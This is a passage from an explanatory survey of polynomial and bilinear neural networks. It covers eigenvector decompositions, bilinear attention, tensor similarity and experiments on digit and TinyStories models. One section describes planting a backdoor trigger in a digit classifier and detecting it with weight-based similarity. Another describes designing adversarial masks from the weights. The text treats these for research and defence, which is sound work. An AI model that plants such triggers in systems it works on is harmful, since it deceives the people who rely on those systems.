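$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

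For the input $(3,2)$, the first term is 6.25 and the second is 0.25, so their difference is 6, the product of the inputs. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, both terms are ¼ and cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The layer therefore responds to "in" together with an earlier "keep", but not to either alone.

In a full layer, one picks an output direction $u$, for example the direction that the unembedding uses to compute the logit for "mind". Let $Q$ be the symmetric part of $\sum_k u_k B_k$, where $B_k$ is the interaction matrix of output $k$. If $Q$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$, then

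$$u\cdot y = x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) introduced this way of decomposing bilinear layers. It is exact if you keep all the terms. No term involves two eigenvectors, so each input direction affects $u$ separately, with the same sign as its eigenvalue. The sign of an eigenvector doesn't matter because squaring removes it, so a pattern and its exact negative have the same effect.

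Keeping only the few largest eigenvalues gives the closest possible approximation to $Q$ with that many terms. This measure of closeness counts all input directions equally, so a direction with a small eigenvalue can still matter if real inputs are large along it.

Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to each other, but features in superposition are not. Suppose an output is $(f_1\cdot x)^2 + (f_2\cdot x)^2$ for two features 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors then point along $f_1+f_2$ and $f_1-f_2$, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and neither is a feature. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* warns that this may limit the method when many eigenvalues are large.

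The method also requires a meaningful output direction. In a one-layer model, the unembedding provides one for each token. Deeper in a network, researchers usually take directions from features that another model learned from activations, so the analysis again depends on a dataset. Without such directions, they can flatten the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. A singular value decomposition of that matrix then ranks output directions by the size of their weights and gives an interaction matrix for each.

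### MLPs in the path expansion

Sharkey used the tensor form to add an MLP to the path expansion that Elhage and colleagues had worked out for attention. He took a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear MLP layer, and kept softmax attention with its patterns held fixed. With 12 heads, the bilinear layer's input is again a sum of 13 parts, the embedding and the 12 head outputs. The layer multiplies two copies of this sum, which gives 169 terms, or 91 after merging those that differ only in order. Each term has a fixed table of weights and multiplies the embedding by itself, the embedding by a head's output, or two head outputs.

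Multiplying a head's output by the embedding can fix the "keep in bay" error, which arises because a single head's effect has the factored form $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$ for an earlier token $a$, a current token $b$ and a candidate $c$. A bilinear layer can do this with two hidden units. One multiplies "keep" (which a head has copied to the current position) by "in" and raises "mind", and the other multiplies "keep" by "at" and raises "bay". The weights for $a$, $b$ and $c$ then form a three-way table that need not factor in this way, limited only by the number of hidden units.

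### Bilinear attention

Sharkey's expansion still needs a fixed attention pattern. To get rid of that condition, the softmax has to go too. A bilinear attention head has two QK circuits, computes a raw score with each, and uses the product of the two scores as its attention weight:

$$a_{ij} = \big(x_i^\top W_{QK,1}\,x_j\big)\big(x_i^\top W_{QK,2}\,x_j\big), \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

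Each score contains one factor of $x_i$ and one of $x_j$, so it has degree 2. The product of two scores has degree 4. Multiplying by $W_{OV}x_j$ adds one more factor, so the head's output is a polynomial of degree 5, with two factors from the current position and three from the earlier one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues encode each token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that depend only on that position. These rotations are linear, so they don't change the degree.

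Riggs, in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, multiplies two attention scores from separate QK circuits. Squaring a single score would be simpler, but the extra QK circuit makes the head slightly more expressive, partly because a product of two different scores can be negative and a square can't.

The main gain is that tokens no longer compete for attention. Suppose a head reads "Keep that in" and the two scores for "Keep" are 2 and 1.5, so its weight is their product, 3. Replacing "that" with "it" leaves this weight at 3, whatever scores "it" receives. With softmax, the same replacement cut the share of "Keep" from 79% to 47%. In a one-layer bilinear model without MLPs, the QK and OV tables therefore give the exact contribution of every earlier token to every logit, without holding anything fixed. The "keep in bay" error remains because a head's effect is still the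 product $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$.

Without softmax, a head's weights don't add up to one, so its total output can grow with the length of the text. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive weight, so a token with scores of −2 and −1.5 gets a weight of 3, the same as "Keep" above.

Another consequence follows from an identity. If $q_1, q_2$ are the two queries, $k_1, k_2$ the two keys, and $q_1\otimes q_2$ is the list of all products of an entry of $q_1$ with an entry of $q_2$, then

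$$(q_1\cdot k_1)(q_2\cdot k_2) = (q_1\otimes q_2)\cdot(k_1\otimes k_2)$$

A head with 64-dimensional queries and keys thus acts like a head with one set of 4,096-dimensional queries and keys and no softmax. Because it doesn't divide by a total, the head can keep a running sum of the products of $k_1\otimes k_2$ with the values, and apply the current query to that sum. The sum is a table of fixed size that holds everything the head uses from the earlier text. By Riggs's formula, this order of computation takes fewer operations than the usual one when the text has more tokens than the square of the head's width. For a width of 128, that is 16,384 tokens (his post gives 1,600, apparently a slip).

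### Degree, depth and the constant 1

Stacking layers multiplies their degrees. If a layer multiplies $q$ numbers together, and each is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the original input, the result has degree up to $pq$. Two bilinear layers reach degree 4, and $L$ of them reach degree $2^L$. Two layers of bilinear attention reach degree 25. A transformer block with bilinear attention followed by a bilinear layer reaches degree 5 × 2 = 10, so a model with the 12 blocks of GPT-2 Small would have degree $10^{12}$.

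A bilinear layer as defined so far contains only squares and products of two inputs, so it gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. A stack of $L$ such layers contains only terms of degree $2^L$. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* that the lack of lower-degree terms harms generalisation, because real problems often depend on terms of low degree.

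Their remedy is to append a constant 1 to the input, so that the layer receives $(1, x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The product of 1 and $x_i$ is then a linear term, and 1 times 1 is a constant. For example, a hidden unit can compute

$$(x_1+2)(x_2-1) = x_1x_2 - x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$$

and the symmetric interaction matrix for the input $(1, x_1, x_2)$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-2&-\tfrac12&1\\-\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\\1&\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

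The corner entry holds the constant, the rest of the first row and column holds the linear terms (each split between two entries), and the remaining block holds the products. A bilinear layer includes ordinary biases in the same way.

The residual stream can be written the same way. Adding a layer's output to its input keeps each $x_i$ alongside the new quadratic terms, and $x_i$ can be written as the product $1\cdot x_i$. Later layers can multiply terms of different degrees. If the first layer outputs $x_1x_2$ and also passes on $x_1$, the second can compute $x_1^2x_2$, which has degree 3.

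### Why the coefficients identify the function

Many sets of weights compute the same function. In a bilinear layer, reordering the hidden units, swapping $L$ and $R$, or doubling $L$ and halving $R$ doesn't change the output. These changes would all appear as differences in a direct comparison of the weight matrices, but they leave the symmetric tensor unchanged.

The tensor has this property because a polynomial function has only one set of coefficients. If two polynomials agree on all real inputs, their difference is zero everywhere, so all of its coefficients must be zero. A symmetric tensor contains these coefficients, each divided equally among the possible orders of its indices. For instance, the term $6x_1^2x_2$ appears as a 2 in positions (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1). Polynomials and symmetric tensors therefore correspond one to one, a correspondence that mathematicians call polarisation.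 Two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if their symmetric tensors are equal.

ReLU weights have no comparable form. The four neurons in

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1)-\text{ReLU}(-x_1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2)-\text{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

compute $x_1+x_2$, and so do the two neurons in $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$. No reordering or rescaling turns one set into the other. Here the equality is easy to see, but in a large network there is no standard list of coefficients to compute and compare. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a measure of similarity that needs no data, ignores irrelevant differences between weights and is cheap to compute, and they think that standard networks do not appear to allow one.

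"The same function" here means the same output for every list of real numbers, but a language model only receives the embeddings of actual tokens. Two different polynomials can agree on all of those, just as $x^2$ and $x$ agree when $x$ is 0 or 1. Models with equal tensors therefore behave the same on every text, but models with different tensors may do so too. This extra sensitivity to differences may help someone looking for hidden backdoors, but it could distract someone who only cares about ordinary text.

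### Computing without writing out the coefficients

The number of coefficients quickly gets out of hand. With the constant included, a term of degree 5 or less in 256 inputs is a choice of five items from 257, where repetition is allowed and order doesn't matter. For each output there are

$$\binom{261}{5} = 9{,}711{,}475{,}137$$

such choices, or about 9.7 billion. Merging the different orders of the same five indices has already helped, since the tensor before symmetrisation has $257^5$, or 1.1 trillion, entries per output. A bilinear attention head reads two vectors of this size, one from each position, and has about 93 billion possible terms for each output and pair of positions.

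For plain stacks of bilinear layers that are 256 wide and have 1,024 hidden units each, the numbers are as follows.

| Layers | Highest degree | Possible terms per output | Weights in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33,153 | 0.8 million |
| 2 | 4 | 186 million | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 8 | 526 trillion | 2.4 million |

A model with 2.4 million weights can't set 526 trillion coefficients independently. It can't represent nearly all of the possible polynomials, and those it can represent are highly structured. Dooms and colleagues use that structure by keeping the layers separate. Each layer is a small tensor that takes two copies of its input, and each copy comes from the layer below, which takes two copies of its own input. Drawn in full, the network is a tree that doubles in width at every level, but all the tensors on a level are identical, so it is enough to store one per layer.

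This repetition also makes it possible to compute with the full tensor without ever building it. Take the inner product of two networks' tensors, which means multiplying all matching entries and adding up the results. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues set out the procedure for bilinear layers:

1. For each output $a$ of the first network's bottom layer and each output $b$ of the second network's, compute the inner product of the two symmetric interaction matrices. Store the results in a matrix $G$.
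2. Move up one layer. If $A$ and $B$ are the symmetric tensors of the two networks at this level, compute

$$G'_{ab} = \sum_{i,j,k,l} A_{aij}\,B_{bkl}\,G_{ik}\,G_{jl}$$

3. Repeat up to the top layer, then add up the diagonal of the last matrix.

The same $G$ appears twice in step 2 because the two branches below each tensor are identical. In practice, the computation uses $L$, $R$ and $D$ directly, and each step takes a few matrix multiplications. Dividing the result by the product of the two tensors' norms gives a cosine similarity between the whole networks, from −1 to 1.

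This shortcut weakens the guarantee for deep networks. It makes each layer's tensor symmetric separately, since symmetrising the full tensor would destroy the tree. Suppose one network multiplies $x_1x_2$ by $x_3x_4$ and another multiplies $x_1x_3$ by $x_2x_4$. Both compute $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. But the bottom layers have no matching entries, so $G$ is zero after the first step and the final similarity is 0. A similarity of 1 still proves that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a lower value doesn't prove that they differ. (One could reply that these two networks really do use different intermediate steps. In that case the measure tracks something other than the function.)

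Dooms and colleagues use the same kind of layer-by-layer matrices to simplify a single network. Breaking up each layer separately can mislead, since a direction with large weights in one layer may hardly matter to the layers above. Their algorithm first works upwards, rewriting each layer so that its outputs have orthogonal weights of length one and passing the remainder to the next layer. It then works downwards and computes a matrix $G$ for every connection between layers. The eigenvalues of $G$ measure how much each direction in that connection contributes to the whole network's tensor. Deleting the directions with the smallest eigenvalues simplifies the network, and the researchers prove a limit on how much this changes the full tensor. Most users of a model would care about the change in loss instead, and the researchers leave a limit on that to future work.

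The running time grows with the number of layers times the fourth power of the width, and the memory grows with the cube of the width. At a width of 256, that is about 4 billion operations per layer, which a modern computer can do easily. At a width of 4,096, a tensor for a single layer would have 69 billion entries. Dooms and colleagues name memory as the main bottleneck for wide models.

### Scaling the input

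A bilinear layer without a constant input satisfies

$$\text{Bilinear}(ax) = a^2\,\text{Bilinear}(x)$$

Doubling the input quadruples the output but doesn't change the output's direction or each term's share of the total. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs lists this among the advantages of tensor networks. He claims that scaling a direction in the first layer doesn't change which later components it affects, or the ratios between those effects.

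This property holds for a pure stack of such layers, but not with a constant input or a residual stream. For example, the two terms in $x + x^2$ contribute equally at $x=1$, but the square accounts for 91% of the total at $x=10$. ReLU layers without biases also have the property, although they aren't polynomial. They satisfy $\text{ReLU}(ax) = a\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive $a$, so scaling the input leaves the mask of active units unchanged.

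A reader of the post hoped that scale invariance would help with steering, which means adding a vector $s$ to a model's internal state to change its behaviour, but soon withdrew the idea. Adding a vector is not scaling. With a symmetric tensor,

$$B(x+\alpha s,\,x+\alpha s) = B(x,x) + 2\alpha\,B(x,s) + \alpha^2 B(s,s)$$

If all three expressions in $B$ equal 1 along some output, the terms are 1, 2 and 1 for $\alpha=1$ but 1, 20 and 100 for $\alpha=10$. The polynomial separates these terms cleanly. Riggs notes that one can compute both $B(s,s)$ and the interaction of $s$ with any other known direction from the weights alone. Computing the interaction of $s$ with a particular text also requires the text. In a ReLU layer, a larger $\alpha$ can switch neurons on and off, so no such formula holds for all values of $\alpha$.

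### Normalisation

The usual normalisation keeps a model from being a polynomial. RMSNorm, a common variant of layer normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so the result never exceeds a fixed length, whatever the input. Only constant polynomials are bounded like this, because any other polynomial grows without limit along some direction.

Dividing each vector by its own size is not a polynomial operation, but researchers have found ways around this for small models. Dooms and colleagues divide by an average size measured over many examples. This average is fixed after training, so they fold the division into a neighbouring matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalise only once in their two-layer language model, just before the unembedding. They divide the vectors at every position by the same number, which they compute from the first token's vector. This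 can make the probabilities sharper or flatter, but it never changes which token has the highest logit, and everything before that step remains a polynomial.

Riggs thinks a tensor network can include the RMSNorm in his larger models, but he only refers readers to a forthcoming explanation. He considers the remaining exception, the normalisation of queries and keys, tolerable because "compositionality is on a spectrum". Strictly speaking, though, the logits of these models are not polynomials in the input and have no finite list of coefficients.

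## What have experiments on polynomial models found?

A polynomial model has an exact list of coefficients, but whether that list is short and whether people can interpret its entries depend on the weights the model learns in training. Researchers have looked most closely at image models, where they can display a direction in the weights as a picture, and have run fewer experiments on small language models.

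### Handwritten digits

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* is the most detailed study of single bilinear layers. The researchers trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on a similar collection of clothing pictures. In these networks, an embedding turns the pixels into a vector, one bilinear layer transforms it, and an unembedding produces a logit for each class. Each of the unembedding's ten output directions therefore corresponds to a known class. For each direction, they computed the interaction matrix and its eigenvectors, then used the embedding weights to turn the eigenvectors back into pictures.

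The matrix for the digit 5 has 512 eigenvalues, and only a few are far from zero. The two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, each in a slightly different place, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvalues mostly belong to patterns that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Networks that started from different random weights learned similar top eigenvectors (cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9).

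A few eigenvectors per digit are enough to keep nearly all of the model's accuracy. In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues kept the ten largest for each digit, counting positive and negative ones together, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. In the later study, keeping only a handful reduced it by 0.01%.

Looking at a single eigenvector can still be misleading. In the workshop paper's network, the three pictures that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the picture, so it probably cancels this effect for a 4. Someone who looked only at the top positive eigenvector would conclude that the network confuses the two digits.

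One experiment used a known rule from a challenge Stephen Casper had set for interpretability researchers, who had to work out how a network assigned yes-or-no labels to pictures. The network answered "true" if a picture resembled one particular image of a 1 or that image's photographic negative. Earlier solvers needed the dataset and a hint. The decomposition method doesn't apply to Casper's network, so the experiment used a bilinear network trained on the same rule. Its decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue, and the matching eigenvector was enough to perform the task. This was a favourable case, though, because a squared term treats a pattern and its negative alike, just as the rule does.

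The researchers also used the eigenvectors to design a faint pattern, or mask, meant to make the network mistake other digits for a 3. Adding an eigenvector for 3 to a picture isn't specific enough, because eigenvectors of different digits overlap. They therefore computed the pseudoinverse of a set of top eigenvectors, which gives one mask per eigenvector. Each mask has a dot product of 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with the others. For example, with the eigenvectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the mask for the first is $(1, -0.75)$.

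The masks for 3 don't look like a 3, but adding them to pictures lowered accuracy much more than adding the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the wrong answers shifted towards 3. In a network trained without added noise, the eigenvectors had large weights near the edge of the picture, on pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of samples. A mask restricted to those pixels also worked. Making the masks took no training and no runs of the network, so the researchers could find a weakness from the weights alone and then confirm it.

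### Three layers as one object

Analysing one layer at a time becomes impractical in deep networks. Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer digit-recognition network by treating each eigenvector of the upper layer as an output direction for the lower one. Each eigenvector produces a full set of new ones in the layer below, so the number at the lowest layer grows exponentially with depth.

Dooms and colleagues avoided this by applying their layer-by-layer algorithm for simplifying a whole tensor to a network with three bilinear layers. They trained the network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that is harder to classify than MNIST, and it got about 85% of the test pictures right. The algorithm removed about 70% of the dimensions between layers with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

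The connections between layers are 256 dimensions wide. A singular value decomposition of each layer separately makes nearly all of this width look important, at least in some places. The whole-network analysis gives much smaller effective dimensions, a count that gives less weight to less important directions:

| Connection | Each layer separately | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
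| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

A value below 2 would mean that a layer uses only products with the constant 1, which makes it linear. The first two layers are nearly linear, since such products make up about 90% of the size of their weights. The researchers could therefore trace the third layer's eigenvectors back through the first two as if those were ordinary matrices. The resulting pictures look like typical digits.

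This is a success for the method, because the layers looked complicated on their own. The test was also fairly easy. A linear model reached only 23% on this task, so the network needs multiplication, but it does most of the multiplying in the last layer. A network with one bilinear layer reached 83.8%, compared with 85.4% for a network with three. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models may contain interactions across several layers that are harder to interpret.

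Their worked example also shows that a short list of features can leave out effects that decide the answer. The network correctly classifies an ambiguous 3 that looks rather like a 9. The feature with the largest positive effect belongs to 9, but many features with small negative effects suppress that answer, and 3 scores slightly higher. An explanation that kept only the largest effect would suggest the wrong digit.

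### Reading a language model's bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues' first language model was a transformer with one attention layer, one bilinear MLP and no normalisation. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. As with the digit networks, they could take output directions from the unembedding and read many predictions directly from the weights.

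Part of the MLP's effect comes from the current token's embedding multiplied by itself. Adding this to the direct path gives a fuller table of which word follows which than an attention-only analysis could. The largest entries after "girl" include "named", "who" and "nodded". The MLP had an especially strong effect on ambiguous fragments such as "pre", which can continue as "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer". The MLP also had large weights for some strange word pairs, which the researchers tentatively attribute to noise or the limited rank of the matrices.

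The MLP also multiplies the current token by earlier tokens that attention has copied to its position. For one head, 99 of the 100 token pairs that most strongly raise the probability of a quotation mark consisted of a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon, as one would expect before direct speech.

These tables give individual interactions. To summarise the MLP's role in predicting a whole word, the researchers chose "swim". Their first eigenvectors captured grammar that applies to any verb. To remove it, they subtracted the average unembedding of nine other verbs from that of "swim" and decomposed the result. One positive eigenvector then responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one to water in which nobody swims, such as rain and puddles. The top positive eigenvector responded both to "love to", which a verb can follow, and to putting on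 clothes, where "swim" may begin "swimsuit". The researchers computed the eigenvectors from the weights, but needed text that activated them to work out what they respond to.

Analyzing deeper models relies more on data. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* examines a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million weights and softmax attention. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layers. These networks learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. One autoencoder supplied features for an MLP's input and another for its output.

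The researchers found a circuit that handles negation. If the story so far makes words like "bad" likely, the model should expect a word like "good" after "not". An output feature in layer 4, which they call "not-good", makes this switch. The opposite feature, "not-bad", points in almost exactly the reverse direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

The interaction matrix for "not-good" shows how the layer computes it. Input features that favour negative words interact strongly with features for negation, but neither kind has much effect by itself. This is the same pattern as in the product $x_1x_2$, whose eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Here two eigenvalues also stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which gives the approximation

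$$\text{not-good} \approx 0.62\,(v_+\cdot x)^2 - 0.66\,(v_-\cdot x)^2$$

Suppose that a feature for negative words adds 1 to both dot products (the numbers are invented). Alone, it contributes 0.62 − 0.66 = −0.04. If a negation feature also adds 1 to the first dot product and subtracts 1 from the second, the total becomes 0.62 × 2² = 2.48, and the output activates only when both features are present.

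The approximation has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Even on those inputs, it leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows what the method can find but gives little evidence of how often the method will succeed.

They tested that more broadly in two larger models, with 162 million and 335 million weights, trained on web text. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with an output feature when the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75, even though the full sum could have hundreds of terms.

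How simple the layer looks depends heavily on the autoencoder. In a separate comparison on the larger model, the researchers trained one autoencoder 16 times as long as another. The longer-trained one had only slightly lower reconstruction error (0.15 versus 0.17), but the average correlation with two eigenvectors was much higher (0.59 versus 0.17). Perhaps longer training finds the directions that the layer computes in a simple way. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so an analysis with the less-trained autoencoder would have made the layer look much more complicated.

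### Comparing networks without running them

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the coefficients to measure how similar two networks are, a quantity they call tensor similarity. For networks $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$, it is a cosine similarity between their outputs, averaged over random inputs:

$$\text{sim}(\mathcal A,\mathcal B)=\frac{\mathbb E[\mathcal A(x)\cdot\mathcal B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert\mathcal A(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\lVert\mathcal B(x)\rVert^2}}$$

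Each entry of $x$ is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. For polynomials, a formula gives these averages from the coefficients, without sampling inputs. For example, $\mathcal A(x)=x_1^2$ and $\mathcal B(x)=x_2^2$ have no terms in common, but their outputs are never negative. The average of $x_1^2x_2^2$ is 1, and the averages of $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$ are both 3, so the similarity is ⅓.

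For deep networks, the layer-by-layer shortcut doesn't reproduce this average exactly, so it can miss that two networks compute the same function.

The researchers can also restrict the comparison to one output. To test this, they trained a one-layer network in stages to recognise house-number digits, starting with 0 to 4 and adding the others one by one. Later they removed 9 from the training data, so that the network forgot it, and then restored it. The similarity for the output "9" grouped the stages exactly by whether the training data contained that digit. Comparing the raw weights or the logits on real pictures gave a much weaker pattern.

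Another experiment trained a network with one bilinear layer on addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112. The network got its training examples right almost immediately but began to solve new ones only much later, a delayed jump known as grokking. Networks solve this task by representing numbers as waves of certain frequencies. Tensor similarity between saved versions of the network showed that it kept reorganising after reaching perfect accuracy, and the frequencies settled only near the end of training.

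The backdoor experiment is closest to a practical use. In a later phase of training on pictures of house numbers, the researchers stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the pictures and labelled those as 9. The trained network classified 96% of stamped pictures as 9. It still had 81% test accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a normal test would not have exposed the change.

The researchers saved versions from before and after the backdoor and compared every pair. Their separation score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them:

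| Measure | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped pictures | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on stamped pictures separates the groups best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no pictures, and looking at each output separately can reveal which class the attacker chose. The researchers give no single-class score for the raw weights in this test, so the fair comparison is between the scores for all classes together. Tensor similarity has a modest advantage there, with 0.24 against 0.15 for the raw weights.

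The test also requires a version of the network from before the attack, which someone who receives only the finished network does not have. Even with both versions, a drop in similarity could come from harmless further training, and the backdoor experiment does not provide a threshold for distinguishing that from an attack.

For language, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million weights. They trained it on about 4 billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of English text, and saved 101 versions during training, more often at the start. Other measures mainly separated the earliest versions from the rest, but tensor similarity also divided the later ones into distinct blocks with sharp transitions between them.

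The researchers also tracked how well the model had learned frequent short sequences of tokens, and this score kept changing through most of training. This supports the idea that the model was still developing, but doesn't identify what changed at each transition. In the digit experiments the researchers had caused the changes themselves, but the blocks in the language model's similarity matrix could mark either new mechanisms forming or weight changes that hardly affect real text, and the matrix alone can't distinguish these.

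### What Gaussian inputs leave out

Unlike Gaussian noise, real text has some tokens that are far more common than others, and its neighbouring tokens depend on each other. Tensor similarity gives equal weight to behaviour on every input direction, including combinations that never occur in text.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues examined this assumption with a much simpler task, finding the second-highest of four numbers with a one-layer network. They trained networks on nine kinds of input and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine. But many of the networks hadn't mastered the task, because a bilinear layer without a constant input gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. Accuracy stayed at about 50% or lower on the six kinds of input that were symmetric around zero.

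The exception had a correlation of 0.61. In that case the last number was always −10, so it was practically never the second-highest. The network learned never to choose that number, and many of the network's weights stopped affecting the answer, but tensor similarity still counted them.

The researchers conclude that the measure works well as long as all the weights contribute to the output. Language may often violate that condition, because most possible token sequences never occur and a model can have large weights for connections that no text uses, like the one from "IN" to "utions". The exception may therefore be more relevant to language than the eight successes.

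The researchers write in the abstract that the measure turns verifying an explanation's faithfulness into "a solved algebraic problem", but the experiments compare networks with other networks, not with explanations of how they work. The researchers acknowledge that they demonstrate change detection more thoroughly than attribution, which means finding the parts of the model that cause the changes.

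### Evidence for individual words

*Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) replaced one part of a trained polynomial model's design to see whether explanations of the model's answers would get worse. Its models classify pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They don't predict the next token.

The main model in the paper is designed for optical or quantum hardware, but the replacement experiment used a conventional version with two attention layers and two bilinear MLP layers. Each attention weight is a squared query-key product divided by the sum of the squared products. When these sums are fixed at their values for a given text, each logit is a polynomial in the numbers $a_t$ that scale the words' embeddings.

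To divide a logit $F$ among the words, the researchers used integrated gradients. This method scales all the words up together from zero and adds up each one's effect along the way:

$$e_t = a_t\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_t}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

If $F=a_1^2a_2$ and $a_1=a_2=1$, the first word contributes ⅔ and the second contributes ⅓. The contributions always add up to the total change in $F$. If $F$ is a polynomial of known degree, a computer can evaluate the integral exactly from a limited number of points, but other functions generally require an approximation.

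The researchers then replaced the bilinear MLP layers with ordinary ones that use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. They trained each version three times.

| | Bilinear MLP | GELU MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| Deleting the top-ranked word changes the answer | 45% | 27% |
| Deleting the five lowest-ranked words changes the answer | 2% | 11% |
| Share of top words that human annotators had also marked | 0.53 | 0.46 |

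Accuracy changed little, considering that the GELU version's own accuracy varied by more than a point between runs. The evidence became less reliable at both ends of the ranking. The researchers also tried softmax attention, but they drew no conclusion from that version because it trained badly without normalisation.

The deletion results matter more than the agreement with annotators. Ranking the last word first, without any model, gave an agreement of 0.585 because people tended to mark words near the end. The deletion results are also limited, because the researchers applied only integrated gradients to the GELU version. They found that a method combining attention with gradients raised the share of changed answers from 31% to 40% in a standard softmax transformer. Another method might likewise recover some of what the GELU version appears to have lost.

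The task also doesn't require much understanding of how words relate. A model that ignored word order reached 77.8% accuracy. When a simpler gradient method ranked that model's words, deleting the top-ranked word changed the answer about 43% of the time. Tongloy and colleagues note that exactness guarantees that the contributions sum correctly, not that they give the best ranking. Deleting each word in turn and checking the answer found an influential word more often, in 54% of cases for the bilinear model.

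### Images and arithmetic compared with language

The results on images and arithmetic have firmer support than those on language, because researchers had more ways to check them against something they already knew or had changed themselves. They recovered a known labelling rule, removed a digit from the training data, planted a trigger, and measured accuracy after deleting most of a network's dimensions. In the language experiments, the quotation-mark interactions make sense to anyone who knows English. The study of larger language models reports correlations with autoencoder features, but it doesn't measure how much worse the models predict text when only the top eigenvectors are kept.

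Language is also likely to be harder than images of digits. Pearce and colleagues give the example of images in which each digit fills only one quarter of the frame. Patterns in different quarters would never appear together, so one eigenvector could contain a pattern for each quarter without the patterns interfering with each other. Words are more like these small digits than full-size ones, because most words are absent from any given text. The "swim" eigenvector that responded to both "love to" and clothing may be an example, and the researchers expect that separating such meanings will require combining eigenvectors with other methods.

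Testing this in more capable language models requires models with bilinear layers. Tarasov and colleagues note that deployed models still use gated layers with activation functions, and conclude that researchers have to train bilinear versions from scratch. However, Pearce and colleagues had some success converting an existing model.

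## What is learned from models trained with sparse weights or other constraints?

A weight-sparse transformer keeps the softmax and activation functions that polynomial models lack, but has far fewer connections. Gao and colleagues trained such models on Python code, with as few as one weight in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream, so someone trying to work out what it does has few weights to check.

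### Training and pruning

Training starts from a dense network. After each update, the training code keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target. A zeroed weight can come back, because the code still computes its gradient and a later update may make it large enough to keep. The researchers also make the embeddings sparse and allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero. The only part that stays dense is a table of next-token scores for each current token, like the table that makes up a model with no layers. It is there so that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

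Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in Python code, and searched for the smallest part of the network that can do each one. They count as a node every neuron, every single entry (or channel) of a query, key or value, and every entry of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search works like this:

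1. Give every node a number $\tau$. If $\tau$ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays at its average over the training text, which researchers call mean ablation.
2. Run the network on examples of the task, and add a penalty for each active node to the task loss.
3. Adjust the $\tau$ values to reduce the total. An on/off switch has no useful slope, so the algorithm substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
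4. Look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

This search already tests whether the circuit is sufficient, since everything outside it is frozen while it does the task. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the researchers froze its few nodes and left the rest of the network running. Performance on the tasks dropped severely.

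### The quote-matching circuit

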